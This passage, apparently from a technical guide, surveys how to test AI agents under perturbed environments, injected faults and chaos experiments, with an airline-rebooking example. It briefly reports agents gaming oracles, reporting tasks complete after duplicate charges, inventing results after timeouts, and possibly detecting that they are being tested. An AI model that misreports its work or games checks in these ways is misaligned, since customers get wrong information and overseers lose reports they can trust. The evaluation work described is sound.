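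*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its pipeline, AGNI, takes command-line tasks, looks for an unstated assumption behind an agent's successful run, and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. In one task, the agent has to count the log lines that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. AGNI stores the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.

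Let *S* be the original reference solution, *S′* the adapted one, *E′* the changed environment and *G* the oracle. An altered task has to pass three tests:

1. The adapted solution succeeds: $G(S',E')=1$.
2. The original solution fails: $G(S,E')=0$.
3. GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new runs.

The second test selects for difficulty rather than validity. A change that leaves the original solution working may be valid, but it wouldn't force the agent to adapt. A tester who wants the average effect of harmless changes, such as reordered records, should leave this test out, because it removes the cases in which nothing goes wrong.

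A model then reads the eight runs and rejects the task if a successful run shows no sign of adapting to the change, or if the agent in any run tries to satisfy the oracle without doing the work. GPT-5.5 fills every role in the pipeline, from proposing the changes to reading the runs, so a misunderstanding at one stage could recur at the next. The fixed instruction and scripted oracle limit this risk.

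Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of altered tasks, with five runs per task. Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on the first set, from 63.6 to 37.6 on the second, and from 56.2 to 39.8 on the third. On the first set, they ran another version that told the agent exactly what had changed but not how to deal with it. This recovered 59 to 82 percent of the loss, depending on the model, so most of the loss can't be due to impossible tasks.

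Grok-4.20 often seems to have gone wrong by recognising the change but not revising its strategy. It recognised the change about as often as GPT-5.5, in roughly 80 percent of runs, but revised its strategy in only 47.1 percent of all runs, compared with 77.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the other models is less reliable. Removing the tasks that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve from the third test raises its score, while targeting the changes at assumptions from its own runs may lower it, and these biases may not cancel out. All the models did encounter the changes, since agents interacted with the altered component in more than 90 percent of runs.

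### Measuring the error of a model-based verifier

Few testers have time to inspect thousands of edits, so many use a language model to check them, as Xu and colleagues did for AgentPerturb. The model's mistakes then affect the robustness score. To estimate how often the model is wrong, the tester needs edits already known to be valid or invalid. People can label a random sample, and the tester can make invalid edits on purpose, such as changing the requested date, linking R to the wrong passenger or disabling both booking tools.

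Let *q* be the share of proposed edits that are invalid, *d* the share of invalid edits that the verifier catches, and *a* the share of valid edits that it accepts. The share of accepted edits that are invalid is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)a}$$

If a verifier rejects 90 percent of invalid edits (*d* = 0.90) and accepts 95 percent of valid ones (*a* = 0.95), 2.6 percent of the edits it accepts will be invalid when 20 percent of proposals are invalid, and 9.5 percent when half are. Whether a verifier is adequate can therefore depend on how often the generator proposes invalid edits.

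In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a judge of agent runs on a sample that is labelled by people, balanced between the judge's classes, and kept separate from the examples used to refine the judge's instructions. The same advice applies to judges that check changed tasks. Such a sample shows how often the judge errs within each class, but its balance is artificial, so the tester also needs the real class sizes.

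*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports such a measurement for a model that judged whether agents had stopped making progress. The model's judgments were compared with those of a mechanical rule on 210 runs, about half of which the rule classified as stuck. The model agreed with the rule on 98.1 percent of the stuck runs and 98.1 percent of the others. The comparison didn't use human labels, so it doesn't show that people would agree with the model or the rule.

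Automatic filtering leaves far more errors in some benchmarks than in others, so a low error rate in one is a poor reason to skip manual review in another. Five researchers reviewed all 1,000 agent runs in *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five of the runs. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of failure. *τ-Emotion-Bench* replayed the reference solutions and used a model to settle unclear cases, but a manual review still found that 101 of 580 tasks needed correction.

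A model can also write the oracle for an altered task, but this is riskier. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had one model write oracles in eight harnesses and compared their verdicts with those of official oracles that had passed the researchers' checks. On tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, with missing verdicts counted as errors. The working oracles erred mostly by rejecting correct work, which would count as agent failures in a robustness test.

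### Faults in the original benchmark

A correctly edited task can still be faulty because the original was faulty. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found 24 of them faulty. They estimate that the faults limited airline scores to roughly 70 percent, and found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked detail. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard that uses the remaining 26 tasks, lists the reasons for excluding the others. Some answer keys name the wrong passenger details or require a cancellation that the policy forbids. Other tasks are ambiguous or request actions that are impossible because the dates have passed.

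A separate audit by Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 tasks. Nine had answers inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks, which made up half the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. This implies an average pass^5 of about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks.

The auditors found candidates by looking for tasks with success rates below 5 percent and tasks on which stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, then checked each one by hand. Any tester with results from earlier runs can do the same search, but it finds only faults that make good agents fail, so it misses oracles that pass bad runs.

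Faulty tasks can also make a loss of robustness look smaller. If half the tasks fail whatever the agent does, a 20-point loss on the sound half appears as a 10-point loss overall. The loss as a share of the clean score stays the same, because the faulty tasks halve both the clean and the perturbed scores. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly on the 26 sound tasks, while measured robustness did not reliably improve.

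*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined τ³-bench, a later release that revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The fixes changed the customers' instructions or the reference actions but left the ambiguous policy clauses in place, so a tester who rewords a customer's message could delete the phrase that made the task unambiguous.

Fault rates differ widely between benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. The program flagged major faults in 77 of 225 tasks in a coding benchmark, 7 of 50 in a finance benchmark, and none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench. An automated auditor can also be wrong, so its flags are best used to decide which tasks a person should read.

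### Testing the oracle

The study of oracle failures measured the effect of the fault described earlier, in which τ-bench's grading program leaves the reference solution in the database. The fault affected the researcher's harness because the harness scored each run a second time, after the run had ended. Replaying the agents' 4,320 runs against a clean database lowered the measured success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The four agents' scores fell by between 24 and 34 points each, and the top-scoring agent dropped to third, though its original lead was only 0.3 points, well within chance.

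The study then planted seven classes of defect in oracles to find out whether a set of eight checks would notice them. The classes were:

- changing the database and never restoring it
- restoring it only if grading finishes without an error
- restoring the data but not the record of actions
- giving verdicts that depend on the order of scoring
- passing every run
- ignoring the database
- rejecting a correct answer because of its format

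The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that were shown to behave differently from the normal oracle. All three misses were the same defect, an oracle that hides its internal errors. The checks also had no test for an oracle that accepts a wrong number because it contains the right digits. The researcher wrote all the defects, so 54 of 57 does not estimate how often the checks would catch unknown defects.

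In the airline example, a few runs with known verdicts can check much of this. The oracle should fail an agent that does nothing, one that claims success without updating R, and one that charges the customer twice. It should pass the reference solution and a correct booking made through the backup tool. Scoring the runs again in a different order should give the same verdicts.

These runs also need testing, because they may not exercise every part of the oracle. Zhang and colleagues delete one check from the oracle at a time and require the verdict on at least one run to change. If the tester deletes the check that there was only one charge and every verdict stays the same, the set contains no run that fails only because of a double charge. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for model-written oracles, applied a similar test and five others, keeping 222 tasks and excluding 45.

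The tester should repeat the known runs on the altered task, because an edit to the environment can affect the oracle as well as the agent. One of AGNI's tasks is to repair Python's package installer, and the edit adds a setting that stops the installer from finding packages. When an agent left that setting in place, the oracle's setup failed and its tests never ran. It was right to fail the agent here, because the installer was still broken, but on a task unrelated to installing packages, the same edit could have made the oracle fail an agent whose work was correct.

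## Injecting faults and recording what the agent saw

Entries 3 to 10 on the airline's test list are faults. A tester can't write them into a task file because their timing depends on which calls the agent makes. The tester needs an injector, a program that sits between the agent and something the agent depends on. The injector lets most traffic through unchanged, makes chosen calls fail, and keeps a record.

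### How an injector works

For the airline's update tool, the core of an injector could look like this:

```
on each call from the agent:
    n = number of calls so far that match the fault's target
    fault = schedule(seed, task, target, n)      # usually "none"

    if fault is "timeout before update":
        original  = nothing                      # service never gets the call
        delivered = timeout error
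    else:
        original  = send the call to the service
        delivered = original
        if fault is "timeout after update": delivered = timeout error
        if fault is "slow response":        wait 30 seconds
        if fault is "false value":          delivered = altered copy

    log(time, call, n, fault, original, delivered)
    return delivered
```

The injector counts only matching calls, so the fault occurs at the same point in the work for every agent. One agent may search three times before it updates R and another only once, but the first update is the same step for both. Li (2026) attaches faults this way in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. If the service would have rejected the call anyway, for example because the agent mistyped an argument, Li's injector returns the real error and saves the fault for the next matching call.

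The schedule should compute each random draw from the seed, the task and the call's number. If it drew from one running sequence instead, a single extra search would shift every later fault.

The two timeouts look identical to the agent, but the booking service receives the call in only one of them. An injector that always forwards the call and then edits the response can't produce entry 6, where the update never took effect. MCP-Injector, built by Iannillo and colleagues, replaces a real server's response even when it injects an explicit error, so a booking may have changed although the agent reads that the call failed.

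### Where the injector can sit

| Position | Airline faults it can imitate | Faults it can't imitate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's HTTP interface | Overloaded model provider; reply cut off halfway; garbled tool arguments | A booking service that fails or loses its response |
| The tool-call boundary | Error, timeout, slow response or false value from one tool | A model outage; a wrong record that every tool shows |
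| Messages between agents | A list of flights that reaches the booking agent late, shortened or not at all | Faults inside a model or a tool |
| The environment | An update that takes effect late or twice; a wrong record in the database | A model outage; damage to a response after it leaves the service |

The easiest place to start injecting faults is often where the agent calls its tools. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, wraps the line of code that makes the call, and *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. Neither approach requires rewriting the agent or the tools. Iannillo tested three OpenAI models on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. The agents gave the right answer in 37 of 45 runs when a tool returned obvious nonsense, but in only 20 of 45 when the tool's answer was slightly wrong.

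A false value injected at this boundary appears in only one response. If the injector changes R's date there, the database still has the true date, and the agent may see it on another read. This is a good test of whether the agent checks what it reads, but it doesn't imitate a database that holds a false value.

Message faults matter if the airline has one agent that finds flights and another that books them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages after the sender finished them but before the receiver read them. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent showed no immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2 percent. In a separate experiment of 3,780 runs, they disturbed the lower layers of the network. The same disturbance could cause different faults in the messages agents received,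 and different disturbances could cause the same fault. Deliberately shortening messages therefore tests how agents cope with shortened messages, but not how often a bad connection would shorten them.

Injecting faults into the environment takes the most work, since the tester has to control the service and reset it after each run. It is also the only position where the results from every tool can be consistent with the fault. A tester can combine positions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures, injects faults into tool calls, model calls, guardrails and messages between agents.

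### AgentChaos: faults in the model's replies

Agents usually reach their models over HTTP, so a tool that injects faults into HTTP traffic can work with many different harnesses. *AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the software engineering conference ASE, replaces part of the HTTP client while the agent runs, without changing the agent's own code.

The injected faults are of six types: an error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30 percent of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of a reply or the tool calls in it, and follows one of four schedules: once, on every call, on each call with probability 0.3, or on the first three calls. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight configurations with compound faults and nine that vary the fault's position bring the total to 65.

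The table shows the drop in pass@1, in percentage points, for four multi-agent systems on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each figure is an average over the fault configurations.

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Fixed pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
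| EvoMAC | Iterative | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The AgentChaos project page concludes that the systems rank identically with all four models, and that architecture rather than the model determines robustness. Its figures contradict the first claim and weaken the second, since EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other models. The figures do clearly show that the pipeline lost at least twice as much as any other system, whichever model it used.

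Other studies support this narrower finding. In *MAS-FIRE* (2026), designs that loop back to revise their work neutralised more than 40 percent of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with another route to the evidence still completed 53.0 percent of tasks under message faults, compared with about 3 percent in sequential and hierarchical systems.

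Tan and colleagues also report that truncated and empty replies did more harm than errors, because agents notice and retry errors but pass incomplete text along. The way they inject errors may affect this comparison. In their sample trace, the injected server error is text in the model's reply, "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." Client libraries often retry a request that fails with status 500, but normally not one that seems to have succeeded. The averages also include cases where every call has a fault, and some of these probably make the task impossible to finish.

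### llmmas-otel: faults attached to a trace

A list of injected faults is hard to interpret without a record of what the agents were doing at the time. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, combine fault injection with such a record in their tool llmmas-otel. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, which records each operation as a span with a start, an end and descriptive attributes.

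The tester marks the places in the code where agents exchange messages, call tools or call the model. The tool creates a span at each place and can inject a fault there, such as a delay, a dropped or shortened message, a timeout, a rate limit or a malformed response. A faulted span keeps its normal type and gains attributes that name the fault, the rule that triggered it and the action taken. The tester can then compare the clean and faulted runs to see where they diverge, but the tool does not do this comparison itself.

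Each span can also store a short preview of a message and its hash, a code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. By comparing hashes, a tester can confirm that two agents received the same message without storing the customer's details. If the hashes differ, the tester needs the full text to find out how the messages differ.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the tool by delaying one call or message by a second. They measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the injected delay:

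$$A = \frac{T_{\text{fault}} - T_{\text{clean}}}{d}$$

In a two-agent demonstration, the mean was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger system of software-writing agents, the means were 48.1 and 59.2, respectively. The researchers attribute this to the delay cascading through later steps.

Chance is at least as likely an explanation. A one-second pause changes none of the text the agents read, and ChatDev's agents can take more or fewer steps on each run even without a delay. If two clean runs differ by a minute, dividing that minute by a one-second delay gives an amplification of 60. The medians, 13.9 and 6.6, are far below the means, so a few long runs account for much of the effect. Comparing one set of clean runs with another would show how much amplification arises with no delay.

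### Why a seed is not enough

With the same seed, the injector responds the same way to the same series of calls. The seed doesn't control the model's choices, the simulated customer's wording or the timing of outside services. Once the agent makes a different call, it may get different faults.

Li ran agents twice in the same simulated world with the same fault, and their first actions after a timeout matched in only 82 percent of 272 pairs of runs. A tester with full control of the model can repeat a run exactly. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) reran 630 synthetic conversations with open models on a deterministic engine and reproduced every token. A tester who calls a commercial model over the internet rarely has that control, and so has to repeat runs and store what happened in each.

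The log must also show whether the fault was triggered. In Iannillo's experiment, agents answered correctly in 15 of 45 runs in which a tool was set to hang forever. In all 15, the agent never called that tool and worked out the answer unaided. No agent that encountered the hang gave a correct answer, so the 33 percent success rate does not measure how well agents handle the fault.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran 500 trials on each of two platforms to test lost and delayed responses, but the logs had no receipts showing which fault, if any, had occurred. Xu therefore classed all 1,000 trials as unknown and ran a new set with receipts.

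The tester can report success over all scheduled runs or only over runs where the fault fired. The code in IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* repository drops tasks in which the fault never fired, and Zhou and colleagues mark message faults as "not applied" if the run ended too early. Measuring how agents handle a fault requires this filtering, but it can make comparisons unfair, because an agent that calls the faulty tool only on hard tasks will be judged only on those. Reporting both figures, with the number of runs behind each, helps readers spot this problem.

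For entry 7, a useful log record would contain these items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scheduled fault | Timeout after the first update; seed 2291 |
| Did it fire? | Yes, on call 4, at 09:05:10 |
| Did the service receive the call? | Yes |
| Service's original response | R moved to 14 June; €30 charged |
| Response delivered to the harness | "Request timed out" |
| Automatic retries by the harness | None |
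| Exact text the model received | Tool message: "Request timed out" |

The last three items are separate because a harness can repeat a failed call or reword an error before the model reads anything. When Li added a layer that silently retried failed calls up to three times, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. Someone who saw only a log of the model's messages would blame the model for duplicates that the retry layer had caused.

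### When the charge goes through but the reply is lost

In entry 7, the airline moves R and charges €30, but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that then repeats the update may charge the customer twice.

The standard protection against repeated actions is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. Xu tested this protection by replaying stored model responses, with no live model, through several versions of an agent's runtime, the software that carries out its actions. When the response to a request was lost or delayed, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version, which used keys, repeated it in none.

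The 66 percent is the share of trials that used two of the three types of action, adding an alert and updating a ticket, not the chance of a double charge. Those two actions were repeated every time. Changing the state of a case was never repeated, because the target accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state. An airline could protect the date change in the same way, by accepting the update only while R is on 12 June, but a separate payment call would still need a key.

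Xu also removed the step that queries the target for the outcome after a failure. The keys still prevented every repeat, but the runtime couldn't determine the outcome in any observed trial. In the airline's case, the customer would pay once and the agent would have no reliable answer about her flight. The test should therefore score both the number of charges and whether the agent found out what had happened. The trials reuse 12 constructed cases, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often real agents fail.

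Li's experiments used nine live models in a sandbox with six simulated services. Each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once. When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they usually read the records before trying again.

Checking before retrying failed when the original request was still on its way. Suppose the agent sends the update at 09:00:00 and gets a timeout. At 09:00:20 it reads R, finds it still on 12 June and sends the update again. At 09:01:30 the original request also takes effect, and the customer pays twice. In tests with this 90-second delay, the six models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, they duplicated it in 74 percent.

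Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how late they can be. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* of the timeout when the original request was lost, and new records take time λ to become visible. If the original instead takes effect after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then every read before the agent tries again gives the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent must therefore act the same way in both cases, and in this one it duplicates the action.

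Idempotency keys worked much better. In an experiment with four models, Li let every write accept a key. Duplicates from late requests fell from 61 to 9 percent, and those from double delivery fell from 74 to 7 percent. Most of the remaining duplicates from late requests occurred when the agent had sent its first attempt without a key.

The airline's test list should include the late update as a separate case. If the update tool accepts no key, the best response may be to stop and hand the case to a colleague. The oracle should count every payment made during the run, including any the agent later refunded. It can't rely on the agent's account, because the agent reported the task complete in 90 percent of Li's runs with a duplicate.

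### The form of an error changes the result

Two testers can inject the same error in the same words and still get different results. Woo and colleagues showed this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They varied whether the error stayed in the tool's message or appeared in a note to the model, whether the failed call remained in the conversation, and whether the note started a new user turn. Some versions added a sentence of guidance, such as a suggestion to retry.

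Five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37 percent of cases when the error stayed in the tool's message. The same five nearly always retried, even without guidance, when the researchers removed the failed exchange and restated the error as a note in the user's message.

The same change did harm in another case, where Llama-3.3-70B should have stopped after errors that no retry could fix. It stopped 95 percent of the time with the original tool message, but only 2 percent of the time when the failed exchange was removed and a note was added to the user's earlier message. When the exchange was kept and an identical note was put in a new user turn, it stopped every time, so the wording can't explain the difference.

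A report on injected faults should therefore give the full text of the error, the type of message that carried it, any error flag, any advice the harness added, and whether the failed call stayed in the agent's context. These results come from open models that always output the most likely next word, so the size of the effect may differ for the airline's model.

The guidance given to the model for temporary failures also included the line "retrying the same call is expected to succeed". That is reasonable for a flight search, but retrying a fare charge after a timeout could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues did not measure such side effects, and they recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

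### What a fault test can prove

In entry 8, the update tool reports success although nothing has changed. If the agent then tells the customer that her flight has moved, the test shows that she received false information. It doesn't yet show that the agent ignored evidence of the failure, because the agent may never have seen any.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separate these cases by recording three times:

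- $T_F$, when the agent receives the false information
- $T_S$, when it first uses the affected fact, for example by telling the customer that R has moved
- $T_E$, when it has seen enough evidence to contradict the false information

Here the evidence is a reading of the reservation after the failed update that still shows 12 June. The agent had the evidence in time only if $T_E < T_S$. Every case in the benchmark gives the agent a permitted way to get the evidence before the first use, but the agent decides whether to take it.

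He and colleagues ran five models on 120 cases from τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The fault fired in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. Their main analysis of the false-success fault covers 141 airline runs, and the models differed greatly in when they saw the evidence:

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
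| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72 percent. In 44 of those 101 runs, the agent saw the contrary evidence, 17 times before first use and 27 times after. Only those 17 runs show an agent relying on the false message despite having the evidence. They make up 30 percent of the 57 runs in which the evidence came in time, and at least 13 of them came from deepseek-flash.

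The overall rate also hides differences in recovery. Both deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra relied on the false message every time. After its mistake, gpt-5.6-terra usually reread the reservation, whereas deepseek-v4-pro never reread it at all. Across all models, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end in 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, but in only 3 of the 17 with early evidence. An agent can drop the claim without repairing any harm it caused, so repair needs a separate check of the database.

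These times are specific to each run, so a tester can't assign them to a case in advance. Among the three models that He and colleagues ran repeatedly, 11 of 89 case-model pairs changed category between repeats. Small features of the tools also affect the agent's behavior. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent reread it fell from 61 to 18 of 115. Without the cue, the agent relied on the false message in all 115 runs.

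Finding the times automatically is difficult. A language model given a description of the fault and the evidence against it identified the exact step of the agent's first mistaken reliance in only 49 percent of cases. It also judged 20 faulted runs in which reviewers had found no reliance, and reported reliance in 16 of them. A tester who uses such a judge should check the steps it identifies as well as its verdicts on whether reliance occurred.

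## Running chaos experiments in staging and production

A chaos experiment injects a fault into a running system to test a stated hypothesis about how well the whole system will keep working. An injector can make the update tool time out for one agent working on one reservation, but the deployed airline agent shares its booking service, model provider and rate limits with many other sessions. It also depends on alarms, failover rules and call-centre staff when something breaks.

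### The procedure

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how the method works on Netflix's experiment platform, using the example of a service that records where each viewer stopped watching.

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal service. Netflix counts how many videos start each second.
2. State a hypothesis: viewers can still start videos when the bookmark service fails.
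3. Limit the exposure. Netflix randomly picks 1 percent of users for the fault and another 1 percent as a control group. All experiments together may affect at most 5 percent of traffic in any region.
4. Set abort conditions. A program receives counts for both groups every second and stops the experiment if viewers suffer too much.
5. Inject the fault. Calls to the bookmark service now return an error for the first group.
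6. Compare the two groups over the same period.
7. Restore the system by removing the fault and the temporary servers.
8. Fix any weakness, then repeat the same fault.

The control group has to run at the same time because traffic changes by the hour. If a storm closes an airport during the experiment, customers will make harder requests, and anyone comparing the results with yesterday's will attribute the difference to the injected fault. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. The study scored an agent's repairs to a computing cluster. Uncontrolled data suggested that reports on past incidents improved the agent's score by 19 percent, but this came from selection bias. In a controlled comparison with a sample of 60, the gain was 3.9 percentage points and not statistically significant.

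AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* that a hypothesis name the fault, the protection that should handle it and the acceptable effect on a metric. AWS also advises against running an experiment that the team already expects to fail. If the airline knows that its update tool has no protection against double charges, it should add some first.

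Abort signals need testing too. Netflix's main monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the platform used a faster feed. Error counts were noisy because one faulty device could send errors repeatedly, so the engineers had to raise the stopping threshold substantially. Totals can also hide failures that affect a small group. If one rare brand of television fails completely, the number of video starts hardly changes. Similarly, the airline could miss a failure that affects only passengers with infants.

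Netflix runs experiments on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers can respond. AWS suggests off-peak hours for early production experiments, so a quiet weekday morning fits both practices.

### Deriving hypotheses from hazards

Teams can also use hazard analysis, which put the double charge on the airline's test list, to form hypotheses for chaos experiments. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by the engineer Yury Niño, uses a form of it called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The team names the losses it can't accept, maps which parts of the system control which others, and lists control actions that would be unsafe, such as a command that comes too late. It then turns each critical action into a hypothesis for an experiment.

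For the airline, the update command is unsafe if the agent sends it twice or sends it after the quoted fare has expired. It is also unsafe for the agent to tell the customer that her flight has moved when the update has not succeeded. These cases suggest three faults to inject: a lost reply, a slow reply and a false success message.

The presentation applies the method to a bank's conversational agent. One experiment adds five seconds to each call to the bank's systems while many customers use the agent at once. The connecting software may then stop waiting while the agent still tries to commit a transaction. But the slides define failure as a timeout shown to the user when the bank has not processed the transaction. This definition misses the more dangerous case, where the user sees a timeout but the bank has moved the money. The success criterion, that everything works well in both sets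 of logs, is also too vague to determine whether the experiment passed. Google gives no measurements, so the presentation doesn't show whether this method finds more faults than choosing components at random.

### What changes when the system contains an agent

An agent's steady state is a distribution of outcomes, whereas Netflix can summarise normal service in one number. In a normal hour, the airline agent might move 95 percent of reservations correctly, hand 4 percent to a colleague, and leave most of the rest unchanged and honestly explain why. During a fault, five extra handovers per hundred requests may be acceptable but five extra wrong bookings are not, and a single success rate treats them the same.

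*Game Days for Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that after the same timeout, an agent may retry in one run, use another tool in the next and invent a result in a third. The tester therefore has to compare many runs from each group.

Uptime and error rates can look normal while the results are wrong. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* gives examples in which every service responds but the work fails, such as a delayed approval or a changed input format. Patil (2026), in *Chaos Engineering Has a Blind Spot. Agentic AI Lives in It*, quotes a retailer whose support chatbot had 99.99 percent uptime after chaos tests. Three days later, it was answering 7 percent of questions about returns incorrectly, and the retailer blamed a shift towards faster, less precise document searches. The example is weak evidence because the article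 gives no error rate from before the tests and Patil holds a patent on a related method, but it is still a good reason to keep checking results after the fault has ended.

Agents may also respond to a fault with actions that make it worse. Writing for VentureBeat, Patil describes a repair agent that restarted a slow service while a shared connection pool was already 87 percent full. The restart triggered a rush of requests that overloaded the recovering service. An airline agent could do similar damage by switching to a backup booking tool that uses the same overloaded database. Odmark and colleagues limit this risk with a controller that saves the cluster's state before certain changes and reverses them if service gets worse. After two reversals, the next attempt has to wait for a person.

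Chaos experiments can also become expensive. Nguyen's *Chaos testing your CI runner fleet* describes a staging exercise on machines that build software, where 30 percent of model requests returned a "too many requests" error. The jobs kept resending 200,000-token prompts at about 60 cents each, and the retries cost $80 an hour, which the finance team noticed before the exercise ended. The post promotes a product for routing model requests, but the same calculation applies to any agent with long prompts, so the abort rule should include a spending limit.

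### What staging must reproduce and isolate

A staging environment is a separate copy of the service for testing. It has to resemble production closely enough to trigger the same failures, but nothing the agent does there may reach a customer.

| Part of the system | What the airline's staging needs |
|---|---|
| State | Sold-out flights, basic economy tickets and partly used bookings in realistic proportions |
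| Permissions | The production agent's exact rights, since an agent with wider rights never meets a refusal |
| Load | As many simultaneous sessions as in a busy hour |
| Rate limits | The production limits, but drawn from a separate quota |
| Recovery | The same time limits, retries, failover rules and alarms |
| Payments | A test account with the payment processor that records every charge |
| Messages | An inbox that collects all emails and texts |
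| Deletions | Copied records only, with a snapshot to restore |

The separate quota matters because a load test that shares the production quota with the model provider could slow down or block real customers.

Salesforce considers a partial copy of a company's data sufficient for testing an agent's logic, but recommends a full copy for testing performance and possibly another environment for heavy loads. AWS describes a similar choice for testing faults in the coordination between agents, where a shared staging environment catches regressions sooner but a dedicated one limits the disruption to other teams.

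Testers must also be able to tell injected faults from real ones in the logs. Iannillo and colleagues do this by attaching a header to each injected response. Testers should confirm that the harness doesn't pass this header to the model, because the model might then detect the test.

Even a good staging copy lacks production's full scale and real workloads. Simulated customers may wait through a delay that would make real ones refresh the page, start a second session or phone the call centre. A payment processor's test account may confirm charges faster than the live system does.

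### When an experiment in production is defensible

The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a widely used statement of the method, strongly favors experimenting on live traffic because it is the only reliable source of real request patterns. But *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering practice, found several authors who consider experiments in production too risky and not essential to the method.

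The published advice for agents leans towards staging. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends non-production environments, and Google's presentation also keeps experiments out of production. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, accepts infrastructure faults in production within strict limits but rules out tool and model faults, because a company can't undo a false answer to a customer.

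CallSphere's rule is too coarse, since the possible harm matters more than the kind of component. Slowing a flight search by five seconds is a tool fault, but it costs the customer little. Cutting off a model provider is an infrastructure fault, yet the backup model may make different mistakes with real bookings. A better rule is to experiment on real customers only if all of these conditions hold:

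- The agent has passed the same test in staging, and the abort rule has worked there.
- The question depends on something that only production has.
- Any likely harm is small and reversible, and the airline will put it right at its own expense.
- The fault is no worse than what customers already meet on a busy day.
- Engineers are watching, and the call centre knows about the experiment.

Losing the confirmation of a payment fails the third condition, while slowing down reads can meet all five.

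Limiting exposure also limits what the airline can learn. One percent of Netflix's users is a large sample, but if the airline's agent handles 1,000 requests an hour, 1 percent over two hours is 20 requests. An experiment of that size may expose a broken alarm, but not a small rise in wrong bookings. AWS suggests using synthetic traffic on production systems when real traffic is too risky. The airline could have test accounts rebook seats on flights it never sells.

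First-hand accounts from operators are scarce, and the ones described here don't compare outcome rates between a faulted group and a control group. Bhatt (2025), in *Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts*, says Intercom had not needed deliberate outages for its customer-service agent, Fin, because regular outages at model providers already tested its failover. During an OpenAI outage in June 2025, Intercom moved traffic to Anthropic's models. Bhatt planned to add controlled outages because automatic failover can hide short failures and give the team a false sense of security.

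CallSphere reports that its staging tests found jobs running twice after a database failover, and that it fixed the problem with idempotency keys. The account, from a marketing blog, gives no failure rates.

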